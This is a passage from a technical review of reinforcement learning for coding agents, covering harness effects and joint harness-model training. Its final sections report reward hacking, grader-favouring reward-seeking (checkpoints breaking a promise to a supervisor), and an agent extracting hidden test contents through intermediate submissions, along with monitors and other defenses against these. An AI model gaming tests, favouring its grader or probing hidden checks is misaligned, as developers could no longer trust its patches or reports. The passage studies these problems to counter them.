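Reinforcement learning added an average of 0.48 points over imitation with Within and 0.77 with Cross. The Cross gain is about one extra success in every 130 attempts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 1.52, but includes zero after correction for the number of comparisons. In the unseen harness, with eight attempts per task, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

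The harness made a much bigger difference than training. Averaged over all versions of the model, the score was 2.14% in Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points. This comparison somewhat favors the harness because it sets a best-to-worst range against an average gain. Aider is also unusual because the model worked there through plain chat, without tool calls. Without Aider, the spread is 4.22 points, still more than five times the larger training gain.

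Some of the spread comes from harnesses failing to work with the model, so a "harness effect" can reflect either better tools or just fewer crashes. In Qwen Code, 287 of 999 runs of the untrained model ended in a harness error, compared with 61 of 1,000 in OpenHands. Another 8-billion-parameter model, Seed-Coder-8B, couldn't produce a single patch in either harness.

### Comparing runs within or across harnesses

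The Within version of GRPO compares a run only with other runs on the same task in the same harness, while the Cross version compares all runs on the task, regardless of harness.

Suppose the model tries the `kernS` bug four times in harness A and four times in harness B. The table gives the advantages for two possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Within, harness A | Within, harness B | Cross, both harnesses |
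|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 of 4 succeed; B: 0 of 4 | 0 for every run | 0 for every run | Success +1, failure −1 |
| A: 3 of 4 succeed; B: 1 of 4 | Success +0.58, failure −1.73 | Success +1.73, failure −0.58 | Success +1, failure −1 |

In the first case, Within gives no training signal, because the runs in each harness all have the same result. Cross reinforces everything the model did in A and discourages everything it did in B. This helps if the runs in A succeeded because of good decisions, such as reproducing the bug first. But if they succeeded only because A has a better search tool, Cross would discourage sensible actions the model took in B with worse information. The model can't choose its harness, so it gains nothing from learning that A is better.

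In the second case, both methods learn something, but Within weights a success in the harder harness three times as heavily as one in the easier harness, while Cross weights them equally.

Cross provided substantially more training signal than Within. The advantage was zero in 55.1% of the recorded runs under Within but in none under Cross, because Le and colleagues had kept only tasks with at least one success and one failure across the four harnesses. The extra signal made no clear difference to the results, though. They trained each version with three random seeds, and in the unseen harness Cross scored 0.62 and 0.05 points higher than Within on two seeds and 0.20 points lower on the other. Its average lead was 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to +0.72.

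Some of the extra signal reflected the harness rather than the model's decisions. A simple classifier given only a run's advantage could identify the run's harness slightly more often than chance under Cross, but not under Within.

### Why the study isn't a verdict on reinforcement learning

The training barely changed the model. Imitation added 0.15 points here, compared with 9.1 in Golubev's experiment, and Le and colleagues didn't tune its settings separately. By their measure of how often the model searched, edited and ran tests, switching harnesses changed its behavior at least 59 times as much as reinforcement learning with Cross did. Almost any difference between harnesses would look large compared with the effect of such weak training.

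One likely cause is the low success rate. The model failed more than 90% of the time in most harnesses, and only 183 of the 1,008 collected tasks had both successes and failures to learn from. A stronger model would produce many more successful runs for reinforcement learning.

The system also made about 81,000 small updates from one fixed set of recorded runs. If an update made the model more likely to run a test before submitting, the system didn't collect new runs to check whether this helped. Golubev's training, by contrast, collected new runs in each of more than 100 rounds. Le and colleagues replaced the data once, halfway through training with Cross. The score in the unseen harness rose by 0.13 points, well within the margin of error, but replacing the data once is very different from collecting new runs throughout training.

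The test in the unseen harness wasn't sensitive enough to settle whether gains transfer. With eight attempts per task, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 to 1.1 points, so it would probably have missed the gain of 0.48 or 0.77 points even if all of it had carried over. No version was trained in just one harness, so the experiment also can't show whether training in several is better.

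Other results are more encouraging. Much of FrogNano's gain transferred; the model is half the size of Qwen3-8B but started from a much higher score. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a harness into parts and trains in a small, balanced selection of their combinations. This improved results in unseen combinations across several benchmarks, model sizes and training methods. It also transferred better to closed harnesses outside the experiment than training in a single complex harness did. Training in several harnesses can therefore produce transferable skills, but the small study shows that it doesn't always do so.

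### One tool, plus training

Another approach is to simplify the harness the model must learn. RepoNavigator, a 2025 system for finding the code that an issue concerns, gives the model a single tool, which jumps from a name in the code to its definition. Reinforcement learning teaches the model when to use the tool. In the `kernS` example, the model could follow each function call to its source without choosing between several search commands. This skill might transfer well, since many programming tools have the same operation.

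But such a system adds a good tool and the training to use it together, so its final score alone can't show which one helped. The same problem arose when Song and colleagues added a similar tool to *SWE-Master*. Separating the two effects would take the same four scores: the model with and without the tool, before and after training.

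## What is gained by improving the model and its surrounding software together?

Three teams trained coding agents while also revising the harness, the software around the model. On each team's main benchmark, the resulting agent scored higher than one trained by reinforcement learning in a fixed harness, by 2.0 to 9.8 percentage points. Stronger models wrote tools or advice for two of the three agents, which accounts for part of the gain. How much a harness helps also depends on the model using it, so the combined gain often differs from the sum of the gains from training and from the harness.

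### Training a model while its tools change

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessAdapt-RL. This method trains Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, starting in mini-SWE-agent, and gives the model two kinds of help during training.

One kind of help the agent gets is a short piece of advice called a skill. GLM-5.3-Flash, a stronger model, writes each skill after comparing two of the agent's attempts at a training task. Skills appear in the prompt during training but not at test time.

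The other kind stays. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the agent's recent runs, looks for problems that recur across tasks, and writes new tools or hooks. A hook is code that sends the agent a message when a specific event happens, such as a test failing.

The system tests each proposed harness against the current one on the same 46 tasks, with four runs per task. It compares their pass rates and their "trainable rates", the share of runs GRPO can learn from, which excludes tasks where every run has the same result. The system keeps a proposal only if it raises one rate without lowering the other. For example, it rejected a reminder to compare the patch with the task's requirements, which raised the pass rate by 2.7% in relative terms but lowered the trainable rate by 7.0%. With 184 runs per harness and no significance test, some of these decisions could be due to chance.

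The table shows the results on three benchmarks, all without skills in the prompt:

| Training | Harness | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | mini-SWE-agent | 42.2% | 19.3% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | mini-SWE-agent | 47.8% | 24.7% | 33.3% |
| GRPO | OpenHands | 51.4% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| GRPO with skills | mini-SWE-agent | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| GRPO with skills | Revised before training | 55.2% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
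| GRPO with skills (full method) | Revised during training | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

On Verified, the full method scored 15.4 points higher than the untrained model. GRPO alone added 5.6 points, skills added another 4.4, and revising the tools and hooks added the remaining 5.4. The model trained with GRPO alone was trained on twice as many runs as the others, so its lower score isn't due to less training.

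The 15.4 points can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because stronger models wrote both the skills and the tools. Tang and colleagues didn't test how much the small model would have gained by simply imitating those stronger models. They also trained each version only once.

### What the model keeps without its new tools

After training, the team tested two of the models in both the original and the revised harness. The scores are for Verified:

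| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Revised harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with skills in mini-SWE-agent | 52.2% | 54.2% | +2.0 points |
| Trained with the full method | 52.8% | 57.6% | +4.8 points |

Removing the new tools and hooks lowered the fully trained model's score by 4.8 points on Verified, 4.7 on Pro and 7.7 on Multilingual. Without them, it scored about the same as the model that had never trained with them. Training with the revised harness therefore seems to have taught the model to use those tools well, without making it clearly better at fixing bugs in general. Across the three benchmarks combined, the revised harness raised the fully trained model's score by 2.5 points more than the other model's (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.2).

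The team doesn't report a benchmark score for the untrained model in the revised harness, which is one of the four scores needed to separate the effects of training and harness. The closest figure comes from the first proposal, which the system tested before any training. New tools for reading, searching, editing and checking raised the untrained model's pass rate by 13.7% in relative terms, which would be about 5.5 points if the rate had started at 40%. But this comparison used training tasks and included skills in the prompt, so it can't replace the missing score.

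The revised harness also worked for a fresh copy of the model. Tang and colleagues trained a new copy of Qwen3.5-9B in the finished harness from the start, again with skills, and it scored 56.8% on Verified, within a point of the full method and slightly above the 55.2% for a harness revised before training. The main benefit of revising the harness during training may be that a partly trained model's runs reveal problems that an untrained model's runs don't.

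### Why hints that nearly gave the answer backfired

Tang and colleagues tried several kinds of advice. For the `kernS` bug, a near-answer hint might include the function's name and the fix, which is to set `kern` before the line that uses it. An explanation of the repair mechanism might instead be that a variable set in only one branch can be missing later, so every path has to set it. The agent would still have to find the function and work out the edit.

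Hints that nearly gave away the answer raised the success rate in training far more than explanations did. But once the hints were gone, the model trained with them scored 45.4% on Verified, compared with 47.8% for plain GRPO and 52.2% for the model trained with explanations. The drop below plain GRPO on Verified could be chance, but across all three benchmarks it was 2.6 points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

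The near-answer hints made many tasks too easy to learn from. All four runs succeeded in 27.5% of groups with these hints, compared with 13.8% of groups with explanations.

The model also got less practice with near-answer hints, averaging 34 steps per training run, compared with 48 with explanations and 52 with plain GRPO. A hint that names the faulty function lets the agent skip the search for it, but at test time the agent has to search without help. The hint also stayed in the prompt during the update, so GRPO reinforced actions that made sense to an agent that had read it. Agent-RLVR, described earlier, removed its hints before the update.

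Very general advice didn't help much either. With a set of up to ten rules, such as submitting promptly once the relevant tests pass, the agent scored 48.2%. Useful advice apparently has to fit the task but leave most of the work to the agent.

### The agent ran fewer tests as it trained

Training went through the task set twice. Between the start of the first pass and the start of the second, the average number of tests per run fell from 2.87 to 1.58 with plain GRPO and from 2.83 to 1.21 in the revised harness, even though the revised harness had a testing tool and reminders to use it.

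The team didn't establish the cause. One possible cause is the 60-step limit on training runs. The average run with plain GRPO took 52 steps, so the agent often had few to spare, and it earned no reward for testing unless the test led to a better patch.

GPT-5.6 Sol responded by automating some of the testing. When the agent prepares its patch, the tool now looks for existing test files that match the changed code and runs up to two of them, within 25 seconds. A hook reports any failures, though the agent can still submit. This proposal raised the pass rate on training tasks by 6.3% in relative terms.

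The second round of revisions also added a tool for undoing edits to a single file and reworded the reminders about the remaining budget. Together, these changes raised the final score on Verified from 55.4% to 57.6% and the combined score on all three benchmarks by 2.6 points. Automatic testing probably made up for at least some of the lost tests, but the benchmark scores don't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

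### All four scores for one coding agent

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the full set of scores. In its system, Self-HPO, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B revises its own harness. The model analyzes its failed runs and proposes six changes in turn, and the system keeps the best-scoring version. GRPO then trains the model in that harness for 50 updates. The system repeats both stages once, focusing the second harness search on tasks the model never solved during training.

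| SWE-bench Verified | Plain harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Model trained by Self-HPO | 64.4% | 69.5% |

The revised harness alone adds 3.5 points, and training alone adds 3.4. Together they add 8.5, which is 1.6 points more than the sum of the separate gains. Most of the scores varied by about a point between evaluation runs, so this extra gain could be noise.

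The result also depends on which trained model goes into the table. Wei and colleagues trained another copy in the plain harness throughout, and it scored 67.5% there, a gain of 6.5 points from training alone. Adding the 3.5 points from the harness gives 10.0, which is more than the joint gain of 8.5. The model trained by Self-HPO does worse than this copy in the plain harness because it learned to work in a different one, so using it in the table understates the benefit of training alone. For a developer who would otherwise train in the plain harness, revising the harness as well adds 2.0 points on Verified, or 2.9 on average across Verified, Multilingual and Pro.

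One Sphinx issue shows how the revised harness can help. The trained model edited the code and the existing tests passed, but it submitted a written summary instead of a patch. The plain harness accepted the summary, so the task failed. In a second run, the revised harness held back a similar submission and notified the model that the submission contained no changed files. The model then created a proper patch, checked it and solved the task.

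Wei and colleagues also let Claude Opus 4.8 write the harness changes, which raised the joint score to 71.6%. Without any training, these changes raised the score to 69.1%. With fine-tuning on the model's own successful runs in place of reinforcement learning, the score was 70.5%. Most of the gain in this version therefore didn't require reinforcement learning.

The stronger model helped more by improving the harness than by providing examples. Imitating its successful runs raised the small model's score to 65.0% on Verified, but lowered it from 54.2% to 49.6% on Multilingual and from 58.3% to 49.1% on Pro. The harness changes improved the scores on all three benchmarks.

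*CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains the same small model in up to eight harnesses at once, while Claude Opus 4.7 writes new ones. On 110 recent repository tasks, the joint method solved 27.6%, compared with 21.2% for harness search alone and 20.3% for reinforcement learning alone. The lead over harness search is about seven tasks, but that is still much larger than the gains in the previous section's multi-harness study, which trained a weaker model in four fixed harnesses.

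### Training a model to edit the harness

The models that revised the harnesses in these experiments had not been trained for that task. Reinforcement learning can train a model to revise harnesses by rewarding it when its changes help another model succeed.

*Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a conventional search, in which a strong model writes and tests many harnesses. The best one becomes the general harness. A strong model also summarizes the search in a "playbook" that records which edits helped or hurt, and in which situations. For each new issue, a small editor model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the issue, the harness code and the playbook, then edits the harness. A frozen model attempts the issue in the edited harness.

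During training on coding tasks, the editor writes several changes for each issue, and GRPO compares their rewards:

$$R=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{s}{80} & \text{if the patch resolves the issue in } s \text{ steps}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The limit is 40 steps, so a success at step 20 earns 0.75 and a success at step 40 earns 0.5. Like the success-only step penalty described earlier, this doesn't reward failing quickly.

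Zhang and colleagues tested the editor on 50 issues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the frozen model, to find out what the training contributed. The general harness solved 50.7% of the issues without any editing.

| Editor | Without playbook | With playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Trained | 49.3% | 64.0% |

Neither training nor the playbook helped by itself, but together they added 12.7 points to the untrained editor's score. The playbook contains useful strategies, and the small editor apparently needed training to choose the right one for each issue. A stronger model could do much of this from the prompt alone. Claude Opus 4.6, untrained for the task, reached 61.3% with the same playbook, less than two issues behind the trained editor. The test issues came from the same 25 repositories as the training issues, so the results don't show whether the editor would help on unfamiliar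 projects.

The editor's changes varied with the issue. For a Jinja2 bug that an earlier code change had introduced, it told the agent to look at the project's history first. For a Django issue, it allowed more steps for exploring the code and testing the fix. For a gunicorn issue, it rewrote the code that controls when the agent gets a reminder to submit.

On 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the benefit depended on the frozen model:

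| Frozen model | Default harness | General harness from search | With trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6% | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.4% | 38.4% | 54.4% |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the improvement came from the search, and the trained editor made no clear difference. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the editor added a slightly larger gain than the search had. Steps per issue fell from 32.5 to 25.9 for Gemini but rose slightly for Claude.

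*Turbo Harness* also covers command-line tasks and benchmarks without repository coding. The four benchmarks involve household tasks and science experiments in text-based worlds, online shopping, and database questions.

### The same approach outside coding

*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an editor on household, shopping and database tasks, but not on repository coding. The editor reads a batch of an agent's failures and writes code that can add information to the prompt, correct or block an action, or help the agent recover when it gets stuck. The frozen agent then attempts the whole batch again, and the editor's reward is the change in the agent's average score.

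The agent's success rate rose from 44.3% to 53.6%. An editor trained only by imitation raised it only to 46.4%, so reinforcement learning produced most of the gain. In these tests, the agent repeated tasks whose failures the editor had already seen. In a stricter test, the editor saw ten failures from each benchmark and wrote one harness change per benchmark. The agent's success rate on the other 1,270 tasks still rose by 8.9 points.

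Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent and then trained a new editor for it:

| Average success rate | Default harness | Edited harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 44.3% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned agent | 59.2% | 64.2% |

Here, editing the harness adds 9.3 points before fine-tuning but only 5.0 afterward, an interaction of −4.3 points, probably because fine-tuning has already fixed some of the same failures. The editor's average gain also varies widely across the 21 models, from 1.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B to 12.3 for Qwen3-4B.

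### A harness can become harmful as the model changes

*WHALE* (2026) alternates between searching for a better harness and fine-tuning the model. It points out that each of these steps changes the agent that the other step has to improve. A harness that suits the model now may not suit it after more training.

*JoMoHa*, in which an Engineer writes harnesses for a Solver, uses the same three non-coding benchmarks as *Harness-R1*. Training the Engineer and Solver in long alternating phases eventually hurt performance on the household tasks. Success first rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%.

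To find the cause, the team tested an earlier and a later Solver with the same saved harness:

| Solver | No learned harness | Same saved harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 points |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 points |

With this harness, success fell by 47.5 points from the earlier Solver to the later one. Without the harness, it fell by 34.5 points, so the Solver itself had become worse. The other 13.0 points arose because the unchanged harness did more harm to the later Solver. Training with a badly matched harness may also have contributed to the Solver's own decline, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

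In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a bug, the harness failed to detect that the sponge was already clean and kept directing the agent to clean it. The earlier Solver finished in 14 steps despite this. The later Solver also finished in 14 steps without the harness, but with it, the Solver looped until it reached the 50-step limit.

*JoMoHa* avoids the long phases by training both models on the same runs. This alone reached 88.5% success, slightly below the 89.5% from training only the Solver. Adding four measures to keep the models in step, including three Solver updates for every two Engineer updates, raised success to 97.0%.

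In this more stable training, the value of a harness still depended on the Solver. With an earlier Solver, harnesses from the middle and the end of training both gave 95.0%. With the final Solver, the mid-training harness gave 95.0% and the last one gave 96.5%. The difference is small, but it would not have shown up in tests with only the earlier Solver.

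## Does the reward measure what developers want?

A reward based on tests measures only part of what developers want from a patch. An untrained agent may rarely exploit this gap, but reinforcement learning can make the behavior common because it reinforces whatever raises the score. There is strong evidence of this in coding tasks with tests that are easy to game, but it is less clear how often it happens when agents train on ordinary repository issues.

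### What passing tests leave out

The hidden test for the `kernS` bug checks the result for the reported input. A patch that treats this input as a special case would pass, even if `kernS` still crashed on similar inputs. Correct patches can also fail, for example when a test requires an exact error message that isn't in the bug report.

Tests don't measure other qualities. Suppose one run fixes `kernS` by adding a line and another by rewriting half the file. If both pass, they get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the smaller patch, although it is easier to review and maintain. An agent can also run a command that deletes unrelated files and still get full reward if the tests pass. A command filter in the harness can block such commands regardless of what the model has learned. The reward also doesn't directly encourage caution, which may be why agents trained with HarnessAdapt-RL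 ran fewer tests over time.

Let $q$ be the share of patches that are really correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong patches that pass, and $\beta$ the share of correct patches that fail. Then

$$\text{pass rate}=q\,(1-\beta)+(1-q)\,\alpha$$

The table uses invented numbers:

| Situation | Correct patches $q$ | Wrong patches that pass $\alpha$ | Correct patches that fail $\beta$ | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
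| Before training | 40% | 5% | 10% | 39.0% |
| Training improves repairs | 50% | 5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Training only gets more wrong patches past the tests | 40% | 15% | 10% | 45.0% |

If the tests' error rates stay the same, the pass rate understates the improvement, here by 1.5 percentage points. But if training raises $\alpha$, the pass rate can rise by 6 points with no increase in correct patches.

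### How training makes a rare shortcut common

A frozen model that takes a shortcut in 1% of its runs will keep doing so at about that rate under the same prompt, but training can change the rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this change with an equation inspired by population genetics, in which a behavior's spread depends on how common it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Once one constant had been fitted on a single training run, measurements made before reinforcement learning were enough to predict whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions.

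In a simple model, each update multiplies the odds of a behavior by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1.05, a shortcut that starts in 1% of runs appears in about 10% after 50 updates, 57% after 100 and 94% after 150. A prompt that lowered the starting rate to 0.1% would delay this by only about 47 updates. However, a shortcut that never appears during training can't spread this way.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on coding tasks in many environments with exploitable rewards, some of them based on SWE-bench. Both models reliably learned to cheat. The habit carried over only partly to new situations, where the models sometimes missed obvious shortcuts or made little effort to find any. Because the researchers chose environments that were easy to exploit, the result doesn't show how often cheating develops in ordinary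 training.

### A reward for code that compiles

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair failed software builds. They had no tests during training, only the compiler, which checks whether the code can be built. A correct repair must compile, but an agent can also make code compile by deleting the part that fails. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 1,110 build failures and evaluated it on 400 others.

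When every patch that compiled earned a reward of 1, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell back. The share of correct repairs stagnated or fell slightly.

The team's alternative was a layered reward that gives 0 to a patch that doesn't compile, 0.5 to one that compiles but doesn't fix the error properly, and 1 to a correct one. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, judges correctness by comparing the patch with a developer's fix, which the team had stripped of unrelated changes. The team also tried a strict reward that gives 1 to a correct patch and 0 to anything else.

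Suppose that in a group of eight runs, one patch is correct, three compile but are wrong, and four don't compile. Standard GRPO gives these advantages:

| Reward | Correct | Compiles but wrong | Doesn't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Strict | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Layered | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |

The layered reward still reinforces wrong patches here, though much less than correct ones. As the model improves, the reward starts to discourage wrong patches. For example, if four patches are correct, three compile but are wrong, and one doesn't compile, the three that compile but are wrong each get an advantage of −0.54.

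The full method also has a strong model score each step from 0 to 1, and training weights the step by its score relative to the run's average. If the average is 0.6, a step that scores 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as normal in a successful run, and a step that scores 0.3 counts half as much. In runs with a negative advantage, weaker steps get larger penalties. The scores don't change the run's reward, so an agent can't make up for a bad patch by collecting well-scored steps, as it can with the checking bonuses described earlier.

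| Training | Correct repairs | Patches that compile | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | – | – |
| Strict reward | 47.5% | 84.3% | – |
| Layered reward | 48.0% | 86.3% | 23.5 |
| Layered reward with step scores | 53.0% | 89.8% | 17.0 |

The full method's final reported result was 53.5%, 15 points above the untrained model. Results with the strict and layered rewards differed by only two tasks, and the strict version started from a model already trained with layered rewards. The experiment therefore supports checking more than compilation, but it doesn't show that partial credit leads to more correct repairs. Step scores made a clearer difference, adding 20 correct repairs while shortening the runs.

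Even after full training, about 41% of the patches that compiled were wrong by the study's own criterion, and a reward based only on compiling would have given them the maximum score.

A judge model assesses correctness by comparing each patch with one human fix, and the evaluation uses the same criterion as the reward, so some of the gain could come from incorrect patches that the judge model accepts. The study is directly relevant to coding agents because its agents edited real repositories through tools, but fixing a build error is a narrower task than resolving an issue.

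### A rising reward can mislead the developer

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, Verma advises looking first at the separate parts of the reward and at what the agent does.

The attempts on SWE-bench tasks failed differently. Training first collapsed, and after several rounds of fixes it was stable but the model still didn't learn. An agent can earn partial credit on tasks it never solves, so the reward can be above zero while the solve rate stays flat. When that happens, Verma recommends checking whether the tasks are too hard for the model.

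Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer can solve some bugs that involve a full repository. With Prefix Sampling, a 14-billion-parameter model resolved 29.5% of SWE-bench Verified, and the much smaller FrogNano resolved 61.5%. Verma concludes that a 14-billion-parameter model can't solve such bugs and turns to learning from a stronger teacher, but these results show that the conclusion is too broad. The starting model, tasks and harness evidently matter as well as size.

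### Are tests still better than a model's opinion?

Tests have faults, but they have a big advantage over a model's opinion of its own work because they run the code, so a confident explanation can't make a failing test pass. Developers can also inspect a test, repeat it and correct it once they find a fault.

A model's confidence is often a poor substitute, as the test of EET without summaries of earlier fixes showed. A separate judge is more independent, but training against it can teach the agent to exploit its mistakes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that models trained against language-model judges have learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to detect, or to impersonate the judge.

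Where tests exist, they are therefore a better basis for a reward than a judge, which is more useful as an addition. Shum and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training went better when they added a good scorer's estimate to the test result, but it collapsed with a less reliable scorer.

### What faulty and leaked tasks do to reported gains

OpenAI estimates that 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If correct patches always failed on those tasks, no agent could score above 70% without exploiting something. The leading models reached 80.3%, so at least 10 percentage points of their score must come from tasks that the estimate counts as broken. For the later high score of 89.9%, the figure is about 20 points. Some of the faulty tests must be too lenient, or the models must have guessed or remembered what the tests require.

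Comparing a model's scores before and after training removes part of the problem. If both versions fail a broken task, or both have memorized a leaked fix, the task shrinks the measured gain but doesn't otherwise affect the comparison. For example, if the outcome never changes on 30% of tasks, a 10-point gain on the rest appears as a 7-point gain overall.

But broken tasks can also account for a small gain. Surge AI's 4.7-point improvement on Pro amounts to about 34 tasks, and if 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, that is about 219. If training changed how the model behaves on broken tasks, for example by making it guess the expected function names more often, this could produce the whole gain or hide a larger one.

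Newer tasks give some protection against leaks, since their solutions are less likely to be in the model's original training data. In Golubev's experiment, reinforcement learning added 18.5 points on Verified, 12.5 on the May tasks and 10.7 on the June tasks. The newer tasks weren't obviously harder for the model, which had scored slightly higher on them than on Verified after imitation. Most of the gain therefore appeared on new tasks too, but roughly a third to two fifths of it may have depended on something about Verified, such as familiar repositories or leaked fixes. Chance could also explain some of the difference.

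### Does training make a model side with its grader?

An agent can also do the right thing only because it expects a reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking (taking unintended actions that earn a high reward) from reward-seeking (reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it). An agent that decides against faking a test result only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it hasn't cheated.

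This is hard to detect while the grader rewards what developers want, because both motives lead to the same behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses a style that its documents say the grader prefers, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that style when its documents say users prefer it, the measure is

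$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model favors the grader. The team measured this at four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

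A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish a coding task. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
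|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. The difference is large because the checkpoint mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Most of these coding tasks are short and simple. The evidence for a growing preference was mixed on programming exercises in a more realistic agent environment. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models may recall the invented documents less often in such settings, so the measurement may be weaker there. The study also covers only one training run.

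vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and didn't find it. Højmark and colleagues had needed many adjustments to get reliable results, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could reflect the setup. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that every coding agent trained on tests comes to favor its grader.

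### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training on many kinds of task should help an agent learn general skills, but *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it may also favor a general interest in reward. In the paper's toy mathematical model, a large enough variety of tasks can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

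Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task, and each update that rewards a habit multiplies the odds of that habit by 1.01. A trick that works on only one kind of task is rewarded in 100 updates, which multiply its odds by 2.7. A habit of working out what the grader checks could be rewarded on all ten kinds, and 1,000 updates would multiply its odds by about 21,000. The general habit can therefore overtake the trick even if it starts out far rarer.

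The same reasoning applies to good habits, such as reproducing a bug before editing the code. Task variety alone doesn't determine which general habit the agent learns. If the tests reliably reject bad patches, working out what they check has less of an advantage over fixing the bug. For coding agents this is still mostly a theoretical concern, since the o3 study followed one training run and didn't vary the mix of tasks.

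### Which defenses work?

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from reading the answers or editing the checks, but repeated feedback can still reveal what the tests contain. Højmark and colleagues describe an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Running the scoring tests only once, after the agent's final submission, prevents this within a run. Training can still gradually favor patches that exploit weak tests, because each run's score feeds into the next update.

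Better verification has produced some measured benefits in training, including the gains from Shum and colleagues' scorer. In the build-repair study, rewards that included a check on the patch's meaning did better than rewards based on compilation alone.

Developers can also add a monitor that detects cheating and lowers the reward, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and removes them after training. In their experiments, this could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

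Human review can catch problems that tests ignore, such as a patch that changes too much, but reviewers also miss problems. OpenAI had developers screen every task in SWE-bench Verified and later still found faulty tests. Reviewing every training run would be far too expensive, but a developer can have people review random samples of passing patches from before and after training, without telling them which version wrote each patch. If 10% of the earlier patches and 20% of the later ones are unacceptable, a sample of 100 from each version gives a difference of 10 percentage points with a standard error of 5. That is barely enough to detect a doubling in the share of bad patches, so detecting smaller changes would take several hundred reviews.
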